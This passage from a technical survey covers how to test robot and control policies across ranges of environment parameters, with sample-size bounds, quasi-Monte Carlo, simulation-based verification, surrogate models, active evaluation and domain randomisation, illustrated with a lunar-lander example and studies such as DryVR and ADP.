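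Bai and colleagues also find that the number of draws needed to find the true worst case grows exponentially. They argue that the uniform distribution needs the fewest draws among distributions with Lipschitz densities. However, their proof overlooks that a worst point in a corner has only 1/2^d as much of Θ around it as one in the middle, so a distribution that slightly favours the edges can need fewer draws.

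### Noise from rollouts

If each of the 299 tests is a single noisy rollout, the bound applies to the chance that the policy fails in one episode in a newly drawn environment. A 1% chance could mean that the policy always fails in 1% of environments or that it fails 1% of the time in every environment. Only repeated rollouts in the same environment can distinguish these cases.

Repetition is wasteful if the evaluator just wants the average. Let σ_B² be the variance of J between environments and σ_W² the average variance of rollouts within one environment. With n environments and k rollouts in each, the variance of the mean score is

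(σ_B² + σ_W²/k)/n.

If the total number of rollouts n·k is fixed at T, this equals (k·σ_B² + σ_W²)/T, which is smallest when k = 1. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) attributes the same advice to Birattari, who studied how to compare algorithms across a class of problems.

The advice assumes that a rollout in a new environment takes no longer than another rollout in the same one. That is true in a simulator but often false in a laboratory, where someone has to change the payload or rearrange the table. If setting up an environment takes as long as c rollouts, the best number of rollouts per environment, k, is about √c·σ_W/σ_B. For instance, if c is 9 and the two variances are equal, the best k is 3.

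A cover needs far more repetition, because the covering argument uses the score at every single test. Suppose we want to know J within 0.05 in all 100 environments of the lander's grid, with 95% confidence that all 100 estimates are that accurate. Each estimate may then be wrong with probability 0.0005, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

ln(2/0.0005)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,658.8,

or 1,659 rollouts per environment and 165,900 in total. With L = 1, the distance between tests contributes another 0.05, so the estimate of J at any point of the square is within 0.1.

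For a given total tolerance ε, a coarser grid needs fewer tests but more rollouts per test. Let x be the part of the tolerance allotted to grid spacing, and ε − x the part allotted to noise. With d parameters, the number of tests is proportional to 1/x^d, and the number of rollouts per test is roughly proportional to 1/(ε−x)². Their product, the total number of rollouts, is smallest when x = ε·d/(d+2). The even split above is therefore best for two parameters, while for eight the spacing should get 80% of the tolerance.

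### Spreading the tests evenly

Random draws leave clumps and gaps, which makes them inefficient for estimating an average. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods use evenly spread points. The star discrepancy D\* measures how unevenly points are spread. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between the share of test points inside a box and the box's volume. For the centres of n equal intervals, D\* is 1/(2n).

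The Koksma–Hlawka inequality, which *Uniform distribution of sequences of points and partitions* (2014) states in full, bounds the error of the average under equal weights:

|mean of the n test scores − average of J| ≤ V(J)·D\*.

With one parameter, V(J) is the total variation of J, the sum of its rises and falls. It can be finite even if J jumps. If a policy always lands when gravity is at or below some unknown threshold and always crashes above it, V(J) is 1, and 10 evenly spaced tests give the average of J to within 0.05. This error bound is certain if the scores are exact, whereas random sampling needed 738 tests for 95% confidence. For one-parameter functions with infinite variation, *An extension of Koksma's inequality* (2020) proves weaker bounds.

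With several parameters, J must have bounded variation in the sense of Hardy and Krause, which is a much stricter condition. For two parameters, we divide the square into cells and calculate for each cell

J(lower left) − J(lower right) − J(upper left) + J(upper right).

The sum of the absolute values must stay bounded no matter how small the cells are. V(J) is the limit of this sum as the cells shrink, plus the ordinary variation of J along the top and right edges of the square. The earlier policy A fails where gravity and wind both exceed 0.776. Only the cell at the inner corner of its failure region contributes to the sum, adding 1, and each of the two edges adds another 1, so V(J) is 3.

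But if a policy fails wherever gravity plus wind exceeds 1.5, every cell that the diagonal boundary crosses contributes 1, and the number of such cells grows without limit as the cells shrink. V(J) is then infinite, so the inequality gives no bound. *On Koksma-Hlawka inequality* (2011) notes that if J is 1 inside a convex polyhedron and 0 outside, its variation is bounded only if the polyhedron is a box with sides parallel to the axes. With three or more parameters, a continuous J with a diagonal crease can also have infinite variation.

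Even where the inequality holds, it rarely gives a usable error bound. *An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability* (2018) points out that computing the star discrepancy of an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard and that the variation is very difficult to estimate. A common alternative is to shift the whole set of points by a random amount several times, wrapping around at the edges. Each shifted set gives an unbiased mean, and the spread of these means indicates the error. However, spacing the tests evenly does not reduce rollout noise. If rollouts within each environment have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.03 from noise alone, wherever the tests are placed.

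### Guarantees for learned robot policies

Experiments on real robots rarely include hundreds of trials. Most use about 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025). *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) evaluates an automated system for training robot policies with 10 trials per task, and lists the 95% confidence interval for each possible number of successes. The interval is 0.72 to 1.00 for 10 successes and 0.24 to 0.76 for five. Each trial involves generating a training setup and training a policy from scratch, so the intervals describe how reliable the training system is, not any one policy.

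*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) derives lower bounds on the performance of policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. For success rates, it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the bound tighter than Clopper–Pearson's but means that two evaluators with identical results can report slightly different bounds. For continuous scores, it bounds the share of rollouts scoring below each possible threshold, for all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a slightly looser bound by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to each observed share, where n is the number of rollouts and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, this adds 0.17 for 50 rollouts and 0.045 for 738.

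Their main hardware test used a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink when the cup was the only object on the table. They added other objects and ran 50 rollouts in each of two settings. The robot succeeded 4 times with another red object in view and 38 times when none of the added objects were red. The 95% lower bounds on the success rates were 0.035 and 0.641. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could accept the policy in the second setting but not in the first.

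Vincent and colleagues also checked the bounds in five simulated tasks, using 1,000 rollouts to measure the true success rate in each. For each task, they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 rollouts. Depending on the task, between 90 and 97 of the 100 bounds on the success rate were correct, close to the 95 that the theory predicts. The raw success rates from the same rollouts were too high about half the time, as expected of an unbiased estimate.

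Badithela and colleagues reduce the number of real trials by adding simulated ones. They run the policy on a few objects both in reality and in simulation, and on many more in simulation only. The estimate is the mean simulated score plus the mean difference (real minus simulated) in the paired trials. Adding this difference removes the simulator's bias, and the confidence interval gets narrower if the simulator predicts real outcomes well.

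One study took a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 real objects, the 90% confidence interval for the mean score was 0.187 wide on average. Hoeffding's inequality would give a width of 0.316, but the study used a newer method that gives narrower intervals when scores have low variance. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width to 0.16, which by the study's estimate would otherwise take enough extra real trials that simulation saved more than 25% of them. For a general-purpose policy, the saving was over 20% when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. In a variant where the correlation was about −0.05, simulation brought no benefit.

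The theorem behind these intervals assumes that the evaluator draws all objects from one distribution and randomly selects which ones to test in the real world. In the hardware experiments, the additional simulated objects came from a separate collection, which Badithela and colleagues filtered to resemble the real ones. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only to the extent that the two collections match.

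Another way to save trials is to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Vincent and colleagues warn that ordinary bounds become invalid if rollouts are run until enough of them have succeeded. Sequential methods allow early stopping by using wider margins. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential method that compares two policies and accepts partial scores. It reports that early stopping and partial scores both reduce the number of trials needed.

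### When deployment differs from the tests

These guarantees apply to the distribution the evaluator sampled. If no environment is more than M times as likely in deployment as under p, the failure share can be at most M times as large. Suppose the lander passes 299 tests drawn uniformly from the square but is deployed only where gravity and wind are both above 0.5. That region is a quarter of the square, so M = 4 and the bound on the failure share rises from 1% to 4%. With eight parameters, all restricted to the upper half of their ranges, M is 256 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

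Some of the old tests still apply to the new conditions. Of 738 uniform draws from the square, about 185 fall in that quarter. These are random draws from the quarter, so their mean score estimates the average there to within about 0.1. With eight parameters, only about three draws would fall in the corresponding region.

A sample drawn from p cannot bound how much performance will change in conditions that p excluded. In the simulated tasks, Vincent and colleagues changed only the colours of objects and surroundings after training. Performance fell sharply in two of the five tasks and hardly changed in the other three, and they could not explain the difference. They therefore recommend testing directly in the new conditions.

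Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because their test conditions may closely resemble their training conditions, as *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports for LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks. The new version adds some shifts that stay fixed during an episode and others that occur while the robot is working. A sample of fixed values of θ, however large, contains no shifts that occur during an episode.

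A change in the policy can also invalidate a guarantee. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) considers controllers that engineers update repeatedly, each time using data from the latest version. A safety threshold calibrated on one version may not hold for the next, because the new controller takes the system through different states. The paper bounds how much the safety score can change between versions from the same starting state, and widens the threshold by that amount. Without such a bound, the evaluator has to draw a new sample after every update.

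## Can test results show where to test next?

A grid or a random sample fixes every test environment before the first rollout. An evaluator who checks results along the way can put later tests where they are more useful. Control engineers use a rigorous method of this kind to prove that a system never enters a bad state, such as a collision, from any starting state in a given set.

### Covering a range with simulations

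One simulation computes the system's path, or trajectory, from one starting state. It is also evidence about nearby starting states if we can bound how far their trajectories stray from it. A discrepancy function β(x,x′,t) bounds the distance between the trajectories from x and x′ at every time t, and it goes to 0 as x′ approaches x. We can treat gravity and wind as parts of the state that never change, so the set of starting states can include all of Θ.

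Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, describe the algorithm in five steps:

1. Cover the starting set with balls.
2. Simulate the system from the centre of each ball.
3. Widen each trajectory into a tube. Its radius at time t is the largest value of β between the centre and any state in the ball, so the tube contains every trajectory that starts in the ball.
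4. If the tube avoids all bad states, remove the ball from the list. If the simulation itself enters a bad state, stop and report that the system is unsafe. Otherwise, replace the ball with smaller ones that cover it, and simulate from their centres.
5. When no balls are left, report that the system is safe.

Suppose two cars must stay at least 2 metres apart for 10 seconds, and one of them may start up to 0.5 metres from its expected position. Suppose also that deviations grow by at most a factor of e^(0.1t), which is 2.72 after 10 seconds. In the first simulation, the cars come within 3 metres of each other, so the margin is 1 metre. The tube's radius reaches 1.36 metres, which is more than the margin, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting the ball in half reduces the tube's radius to 0.68 metres. Both halves then pass if the cars also stay about 3 metres apart in the two new simulations.

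If β is correct, the verdict is correct. The algorithm always finishes if the system is safe with some margin, because the tubes narrow as the balls shrink. If a trajectory only just touches the bad states, the algorithm could split balls forever. Donzé and Maler (2007), in *Systematic Simulation Using Sensitivity Analysis*, therefore let the user set a tolerance, and their algorithm returns "uncertain" once the tubes are narrower than this tolerance.

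Donzé and Maler's main contribution was a practical way to measure how much a simulation covers. Many numerical solvers can calculate both a trajectory and how sensitive each later state is to the starting state. Multiplying this sensitivity by the radius of the ball gives the radius of the tube. The result is exact if the system's equations are linear in the state. For other systems, the error shrinks with the square of the ball's radius, but the size of the error is generally unknown, so the tube is an approximation and the verdict is not strictly a proof.

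Donzé and Maler also split only the balls whose tubes touch bad states. One of their examples is a linear system with 50 state variables, two of which have uncertain initial values, and a limit on one variable. With the limit at 2.6, the algorithm proved the system safe after one simulation. With the limit at 2.5, it returned "uncertain" after 25 simulations at a tolerance of 0.1, and found a real violation after 63 simulations at a tolerance of 0.01.

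If the equations are known, there is also a strict bound. If L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the function that gives the state's rate of change, then |x − x′|·e^(L_f·t) is always a valid discrepancy function. But Fan and Mitra (2015) point out in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* that it grows exponentially even for some systems whose trajectories converge. The earlier growth factor ν has the same weakness. Fan and Mitra instead bound the rate at which nearby trajectories separate along each simulation, and this rate can be negative.

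The same procedure works directly on scores if we know L. Suppose the lander's policy passes in an environment if J is at least 0.5, and let L = 4. A test with a score of 1 then clears every environment within 0.5/4 = 0.125 of it, while a test with a score of 0.6 clears only those within 0.025. A fixed grid needs 400 tests to be sure of clearing the square when scores can be as low as 0.6. Suppose the evaluator instead starts with 16 tests, and 15 of them score 1, which clears their cells. The test in the last cell, in the corner with strong gravity and strong wind, scores 0.7. The evaluator divides that cell into 25 smaller cells and tests the 24 new centres. If they all score at least 0.6, the policy passes everywhere on the square, and the evaluator has used 40 tests instead of 400.

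### Estimating sensitivity from a black box

Engineers often have a simulator but no usable equations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, present a tool for this case. It assumes that the discrepancy function has the form |x − x′|·K·e^(γt) and estimates K and γ from simulations. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ γ·t + ln K.

Each pair of simulated trajectories gives one point per recorded time on a plot of this log ratio against time. Of all the straight lines that lie above every point, DryVR picks the one that is lowest at the end of the time range, which keeps the tubes narrow.

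Fan and colleagues use essentially the earlier bound for the lowest of n scores. By their formula, 300 independent draws are enough for 95% confidence that at most 1% of all points, weighted by the distribution of the draws, lie above the line. That number is too low, because the proof assumes the line was fixed before the points were drawn, whereas DryVR chooses it using those points. The line has two adjustable numbers, γ and ln K, so the sharper condition from the scenario approach, with two design variables, requires 473 draws.

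DryVR's points are not independent either. Twenty simulations give 190 pairs, each with hundreds or thousands of recorded times, but all the points come from only 20 random starting states. Experiments provide better evidence. Fan and colleagues estimated discrepancy functions for dozens of driving and engine modes and checked each on 1,000 new simulations. The bound was correct at 96% of the points with more than 10 training simulations, and at over 99.9% with more than 20.

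The guarantee covers at best most pairs of trajectories, but the verification step needs the bound to hold for all of them. The exceptions could be important, because if one trajectory clears a wall and its neighbour hits it, the bound fails for the pairs that straddle the boundary between success and failure. A "safe" verdict from DryVR therefore means that the system is safe if the estimated bound is right.

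On a laptop, DryVR classified each of the eight problems in its main table in under four minutes, finding five safe and three unsafe. In one problem, a car overtakes another. DryVR found the manoeuvre safe when the rear car started between positions −1 and 1 and the front car between 14 and 16, but it found a collision when the front car started between 4 and 6.5.

Fan and colleagues later used DryVR to map emergency braking over two environment parameters, the distance between two cars (40 to 50 metres) and the second car's reaction time (0.7 to 2.4 seconds). Both cars start at 30 metres per second. For each of 170 rectangles covering this range, DryVR either proved that no collision occurs or computed an upper bound on the collision speed. The worst case was a bound of 17.5 metres per second, for a distance of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds. The same simulations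 also gave an average of 2.86 metres per second when the rectangles were weighted by their estimated probabilities, assuming that distance and reaction time are independent.

### Why scores cannot certify a Lipschitz constant

An evaluator without a derived value of L may want to use the steepest slope between any two test scores. Suppose the lander's gravity is fixed and the evaluator tests ten evenly spaced wind strengths from 0.05 to 0.95. The scores fall steadily from 0.95 to 0.77, so every pair of tests gives a slope of 0.2. The covering radius is 0.05, so if L = 0.2, the policy would score at least 0.76 at every wind strength in the range.

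But the policy might crash at a wind strength of 0.5, perhaps because gusts of that strength make the craft rock in time with its corrections. Suppose J drops from 0.86 at a wind strength of 0.49 to 0 at 0.5, then recovers by 0.51. No test is close enough to reveal this dip. Its slope is about 86, more than 400 times the estimate. One extra test at a random wind strength would have a 2% chance of landing in it.

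More tests are more likely to reveal such a dip, but they can never rule out a narrower one. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that no upper bound on the constant can be estimated unless every point has been sampled. Keslin does prove that a lower confidence bound approaches the true constant as the number of randomly drawn test points grows. The proof assumes normally distributed noise with bounded variance, a closed and bounded range, and more than three repetitions at each point. It doesn't show how many tests a close estimate requires.

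An upper bound on the slope of J requires an extra assumption. With one parameter, one such assumption is that the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. The slope between two neighbouring tests equals J's slope somewhere between them, so J's slope anywhere in that interval differs from that value by at most M times the spacing. With M = 5 and a spacing of 0.1, J's slope between the outermost wind tests is at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. This rules out the dip, but it depends on the assumed value of M, which is no easier to certify from scores than L.

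Other methods assume random sampling and reach weaker conclusions. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects the steepest observed slope for bounded noise. If each score may be off by 0.02, a difference of 0.05 between two tests proves only that the real difference is at least 0.01. The paper then uses the same theorem as DryVR to conclude that the estimate is probably close to the true constant. However, the theorem limits only the share of pairs steeper than the estimate. In the example with the dip, more than 96% of random pairs are no steeper than 0.2.

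*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) picks its estimate from a list of possible constants, such as successive powers of 2, instead of using the raw slope. With enough random tests, the estimate settles on the right entry. The number of tests needed depends on how many pairs of points are steeper than the next lower entry. For the dip, that lower entry is 64, and fewer than one random pair in 3,000 is that steep. The paper also shows that estimating the constant gets harder as the number of parameters grows, whatever the function. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses a worst case in which the function is steepest at a single point. An estimate can then be accurate only if two samples land near that point.

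### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a statistical model fitted to the test results. It predicts J at untested parameters, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and replaces the strict limit L with an assumption about which surfaces are likely.

The standard example is a Gaussian process, which treats the values of J at any set of environments as jointly normally distributed. Before any tests, the prediction is the same value m everywhere. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between J at θ and J at θ′. A common choice is

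k(θ,θ′) = s²·exp(−Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ′)²/ℓᵢ²),

where s is the standard deviation before testing and the length scale ℓᵢ determines how quickly the similarity fades along parameter i. After n tests with scores y, the prediction at θ is

m + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m), with variance s² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here k lists the covariances between θ and the tests, K contains the covariances among the tests, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the rollout noise.

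Suppose there is one parameter, the prior mean is m = 0.5, the prior standard deviation is s = 0.3, the length scale is ℓ = 0.2, and there is no noise. A single test scores 0.9. At a distance of 0.1 from the test, the prediction is 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.19. At a distance of 0.4, the prediction is 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.30, almost the same as before the test. A smoother kernel with ℓ = 0.4 would reduce the standard deviation at a distance of 0.1 to 0.10, so the same score would support a much more confident claim there.

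In practice, software chooses the length scales that best fit the scores. A parameter that hardly affects performance gets a long length scale, so it needs few tested values, as in the unequal grids described earlier. But the fitted length scales have the same problem as L. Ten scores on a straight line lead to a long length scale, and the model then gives very little uncertainty at a wind strength of 0.5, where the policy crashes. The kernel above also assumes an extremely smooth surface, so it poorly suits a J that jumps.

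The formula for the variance does not include the scores y, so if the kernel stays fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the tests are. An evaluator who always tests the most uncertain point could therefore list every test in advance, and the result is a space-filling design. Scores influence the choice of tests only if the evaluator uses them to update the kernel or chooses tests by a criterion other than uncertainty.

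### The next test depends on the goal

Suppose an environment counts as a pass if the policy scores at least 0.5 there. The model predicts a score of 0.9 for environment X, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 0.55 for environment Y, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An evaluator who wants to estimate scores across the whole range of environments would test X, because its prediction is less certain. Y is the better choice for finding the boundary between passing and failing, since its chance of failing under the model is 16%, compared with 0.4% for X.

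A test is useful for estimating the average under p if it makes that estimate more certain. This depends on how likely similar environments are, so testing X is almost useless if the craft will rarely meet such conditions. It also matters that errors in opposite directions cancel in an average but not in a map.

An evaluator who uses earlier results to choose tests can't estimate the policy's average performance by averaging the test scores. Suppose the policy fails in 5% of environments and passes in the rest, and the evaluator puts half the tests in the failure region to find its edge. The mean score is then 0.5, while the true average is 0.95. Averaging the surrogate's predictions over Θ avoids this bias, as long as the surrogate is accurate.

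A known Lipschitz constant can also replace the kernel in a search for the pass-fail boundary. In the earlier example with L = 4, a score of 0.3 shows that every environment within 0.05 of the tested one fails. Keslin extends this reasoning to noisy scores. The method classifies an environment as failing if every function that satisfies the Lipschitz condition and passes there is too far from the observed means to be plausible. This keeps the chance of wrongly failing any one environment below a chosen level, but it can leave many failing environments unclassified.

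### Active evaluation of robot policies

Two studies measured how much adaptive testing saves in robotics. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested π0, a general-purpose model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on 120 to 160 human demonstrations per task, then used it to control a robot arm in three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. They gave credit for partial progress, scoring the pot task from 0 to 6, for example.

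Liao and colleagues varied three factors: the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the height of the table (1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level) and the position of a camera (back, right or between the two). The demonstrations covered only half of the table, two of the heights and two of the camera positions. They skipped positions the arm couldn't reach and ran every other combination once, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each.

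This complete record let Liao and colleagues replay different testing strategies without using the robot again. Each active strategy began with 30 random trials and then chose the rest one at a time, up to 100. The baseline drew all its trials at random and fitted a Gaussian process to them. Both approaches then predicted the score of every combination, and the researchers compared these predictions with the recorded scores.

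Active testing typically matched the baseline's best prediction error with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. On a measure that also rewards accurate uncertainty, it typically needed 50 to 65 fewer. Its results also varied less from run to run, which is useful to an evaluator who can do only one run. The best combination used four neural networks as the surrogate and tested where they disagreed most. Disagreement is a better guide than total uncertainty when outcomes are noisy. If all four networks predict that a policy succeeds half the time in some environment, its next outcome is uncertain, but another trial there would teach the evaluator little.

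Choosing tests actively may not account for all of the savings. The best active method used neural networks while the random-testing baseline used a Gaussian process, so some of the active method's advantage may come from the surrogate model. Active methods that also used a Gaussian process allow a fairer comparison, and most of them at least matched random testing. The experiments also lacked a comparison with an evenly spaced design. Since testing where a Gaussian process is most uncertain spreads the tests out, a good fixed design might have saved many of the same trials.

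The replay had limits. Each combination had only one recorded score, and Liao and colleagues treated the policy's randomness as negligible because its behaviour had looked consistent in repeated trials. They still suspect that noise is one reason no method's error fell to zero. They also found that the effects of changing several factors roughly added up. When effects combine this way, results at one table height help predict results at others, which may help explain why 100 trials could represent more than 700 combinations. The scores were most sensitive to object position and least sensitive to table height, but the height changed by only an inch between familiar and new conditions, whereas the camera moved by about 2.5 feet.

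In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) considered several policies and many tasks at once. They replayed existing results for 5 policies on 81 real-world tasks, 4 policies on 29 real-world tasks, and 10 policies on 50 simulated tasks. They also used 11 snapshots of one simulated policy from different stages of training.

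Tasks such as opening a drawer and pulling a lever can't be placed on a common physical scale, so Anwar and colleagues judged their similarity by the wording of the instructions, giving most weight to the verbs. This predicted results better than treating tasks as unrelated, but worse than using similarities fitted to the full results, which an evaluator would not have in advance.

Their surrogate was a small neural network that predicted a distribution of outcomes for each policy and task. To choose a trial, they divided the expected gain in information by

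λ·(cost of switching tasks) + 1,

where λ sets how much switching matters. A slightly less informative trial could therefore win if the objects were already on the table. They ran each strategy for 1,500 trials. The baselines chose either a random policy and task, or a random task on which they tested every policy three times.

For the same testing effort, choosing trials by information gave clearly better estimates of mean performance, but only marginally and inconsistently better predictions of the full distribution of outcomes. Testing all policies on one task before moving on was generally more efficient in the two real-world datasets, where there were few policies. Anwar and colleagues note that their method accounts for only the next trial, although a switch that takes a lot of effort may prove useful several trials later. They also say that finding the worst tasks, or ranking the policies,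 would need different rules for choosing trials.

### Searching for failures

An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether the policy ever fails can treat testing as an optimisation problem. The optimiser proposes an environment, then uses the policy's score there to propose another that may score lower. This requires no knowledge of how the simulator or the policy works. With a surrogate, one rule is to test next where the predicted score minus two standard deviations is lowest. For X and Y above, these values are 0.6 and 0.45, so the next test is Y.

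The search works much better if the score shows how close the policy came to failing. If every safe landing scores 1 and every crash 0, the optimiser has no way to rank safe landings by how close they came to a crash. The speed at touchdown would be a more informative score. Ratschan and Smaus (2009) use a simplified model of the system to estimate whether a simulation is approaching an unsafe state. Because the system may be safe, their algorithm alternates between searching for an error and trying to prove that there is none.

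A single confirmed failure shows that the policy does not meet the requirement across the whole range, however the evaluator found it. If rollouts are noisy, confirming a failure means repeating the test in the same environment. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that the policy does meet the requirement. Dang, Maler and colleagues describe a search that grows a tree of trajectories into poorly covered parts of the state space. As the number of steps grows without limit, the search comes arbitrarily close to every reachable state with probability 1, but after a finite number of steps it shows only whether one of the simulated trajectories broke the requirement.

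In the wind example, scores fall as the wind gets stronger, so an optimiser would move toward the strongest wind. It could run 1,000 tests there, find a lowest score of 0.76, and never test near the dip at 0.5, because the scores outside the dip give no indication that it exists. The 40 tests in the earlier example prove that the policy passes everywhere if L is at most 4, and 299 random tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of environments fail. The optimiser's 1,000 tests support neither claim, because they are too clustered to form a cover and are not independent draws from p.

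After the search, the evaluator can still draw some conclusions about the whole range of environments. If the evaluator knows L, the limit on how fast the score can change between environments, each passing score rules out failures within some distance of its test, and only the environments outside these regions need more tests. If the search began with random tests, those tests still give a loose upper bound on the share of environments where the policy fails. For example, thirty random tests without a failure give a bound of about 9.5% at 95% confidence.

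### How much adaptive testing can save

Adaptive testing needed 40 tests instead of 400 because most of the square scored far above the pass mark and a few tests could clear it. If every environment had scored 0.6, each of the first 16 tests would have cleared only a small square around it, and the evaluator would have had to split all 16 cells. The total would have been 400, the same as for the fixed grid. This agrees with the earlier proof that adaptive testing cannot improve the worst-case guarantee for Lipschitz functions.

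Many real surfaces are probably closer to the favourable case. A trained policy tends to do well over a broad region and badly in some other region, with a fairly narrow zone between them. With two parameters, a straight boundary crosses fewer than 2k of the k² cells in a grid, so halving the cell size near the boundary roughly doubles the number of tests there instead of quadrupling it. With eight parameters, the boundary has seven dimensions, so halving the cell size still multiplies the number of tests near it by about 128.

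Test results can also show how much remains unknown. *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators* (2013) constructs a function that matches all the scores so far, is no steeper than the steepest observed slope, and is constant over as much of the range as possible. The true scores are hardest to predict where this function is constant, because they could rise or fall there. Where matching the observed scores requires the maximum slope, the true scores cannot vary without exceeding that limit. From the size of the constant region, the paper derives a lower bound on how many more tests might be necessary. If that number is more than the evaluator can run, a guarantee over the whole range is impossible, even under the optimistic assumption that the true slope never exceeds the steepest one observed.

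## How does test coverage relate to domain randomisation?

Domain randomisation also runs a policy in many environments from Θ, but to train the policy. It maximises the average score ∫ J(π,θ) p(θ) dθ, where p is usually uniform over the training range. A cover instead supports the claim that, in every environment, J is at most L·r below the score in the nearest test.

Scores from training don't form a cover for the finished policy, because each comes from one noisy rollout of an earlier version of that policy. This is true even though a long training run may sample millions of settings, more densely than any feasible test grid.

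### What a high average allows

Suppose training on the lander's square could produce either policy A from the earlier example, which scores 0 where gravity and wind both exceed 0.776 and 1 elsewhere, or policy B, which scores 0.9 everywhere. A is better under domain randomisation because its average score is 0.95, compared with 0.9 for B. Learning to land in the corner where A fails would add only about 0.05 to A's average, so the average would fall if this also lowered the score in every other environment by more than about 0.053.

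A policy can fail in the target system even if its training range includes that system's true parameters. Policy A would fail in this way if the real craft flies in the bad corner. This contradicts the common expectation, stated in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), that a policy will be able to perform in the target system if the training range includes its true parameters.

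Continuity limits how deep such a failure can be. Let the lowest score be 1 − h. At distance t from the worst environment, J is at most 1 − h + L·t, so a deep failure also lowers the scores around it. The average suffers least when the worst environment is in a corner of the unit cube. Adding up the shortfall around a corner gives, for h up to L,

average of J ≤ 1 − h^(d+1)/((d+1)·L^d).

With L = 1 and two parameters, an average of 0.95 therefore guarantees a score of at least 0.47 everywhere. To guarantee at least 0.95 everywhere, the average would have to be about 0.99996. If the average is 0.95, the score could be as low as 0.09 with L = 1 and eight parameters, and it could be 0 with L = 4 and two parameters.

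In practice, researchers often report only the average. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents training software for the Gazebo robot simulator, compares two policies that balance a pendulum on a quadrotor. One trained with fixed physical parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 random episodes, the average reward was 440 for the fixed version and 643 for the randomised one. The reported spread also rose, from 176 to 232. These figures don't show which settings produced the low scores.

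### Active Dynamics Preference

An environment drawn uniformly from the range may be far too hard for a policy early in training. *Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022) therefore proposes Active Dynamics Preference (ADP), which selects more useful environments from the same range.

In each round, ADP draws 30 settings from the range and 10 from a store of the 40 it used most recently. It ranks them by how informative they are and by how rarely training has used them, then runs the policy in the 10 ranked highest. A setting is informative if the learner's predictions of future reward were badly wrong there. If an environment is much too hard, the policy fails every time and the failure is easy to predict, so the largest errors should occur at the edge of the policy's ability. ADP gives rarity a weight of either 0.2 or 0.8 and favours the weight that has more often been followed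 by a better score in a separate set of validation environments.

Random draws almost never repeat a friction value exactly, so ADP has to pool results from similar settings. Xu and colleagues justify this with a performance continuity hypothesis, their version of the Lipschitz condition on J. They divide each parameter's range into bins 0.01 times as wide as the default value. One table records the prediction errors for each bin, and another records how often training has used that bin.

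As printed, the hypothesis requires only that some L exist for any two settings. If L may differ from pair to pair, this rules nothing out, because dividing the difference in score by the distance gives a suitable L for any two settings, even if the score changes sharply between them. The sensible reading is that one L holds for all pairs. The tables also carry results over from one version of the policy to the next, so the same L should hold for all recent versions, much as SHED's fixed evaluation set needed equicontinuity across students.

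Even then, the hypothesis is about scores, whereas the tables contain prediction errors and counts. Two neighbouring environments could both have J = 0.5 but very different prediction errors, if every episode scores 0.5 in one, and half the episodes score 1 and half score 0 in the other.

Xu and colleagues tested ADP on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". They varied physical parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their defaults in training, between 0.5 and 1.5 in validation, and between 0.2 and 2.0 in testing. When they varied one parameter at a time, they tested ten multiples of its default, from 0.2 to 2.0. Only three of these were in the training range, and five were outside the validation range.

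They compared ADP with uniform randomisation and with two methods that emphasise the worst case, EPOpt and RARL. EPOpt, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, spent the second half of training in this comparison on the worst-scoring tenth of episodes. RARL trains the policy against an adversary that pushes the robot. In 16 tests with one varying parameter, ADP did better than uniform randomisation on the walker and half-cheetah and about equally well on the hopper and ant. RARL was nearly always the worst. ADP also did best when two parameters varied, on the hopper and the walker.

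The test set consisted of 1,000 environments drawn at random, with seven parameters varying. If the draws were uniform, the expected number of environments with all seven parameters in the training range would be less than one.

| Robot (mean return ± reported spread) | EPOpt | Uniform randomisation | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,038 ± 693 | 804 ± 464 | 956 ± 644 |
| Walker | 1,617 ± 812 | 1,738 ± 1,033 | 2,155 ± 1,037 |
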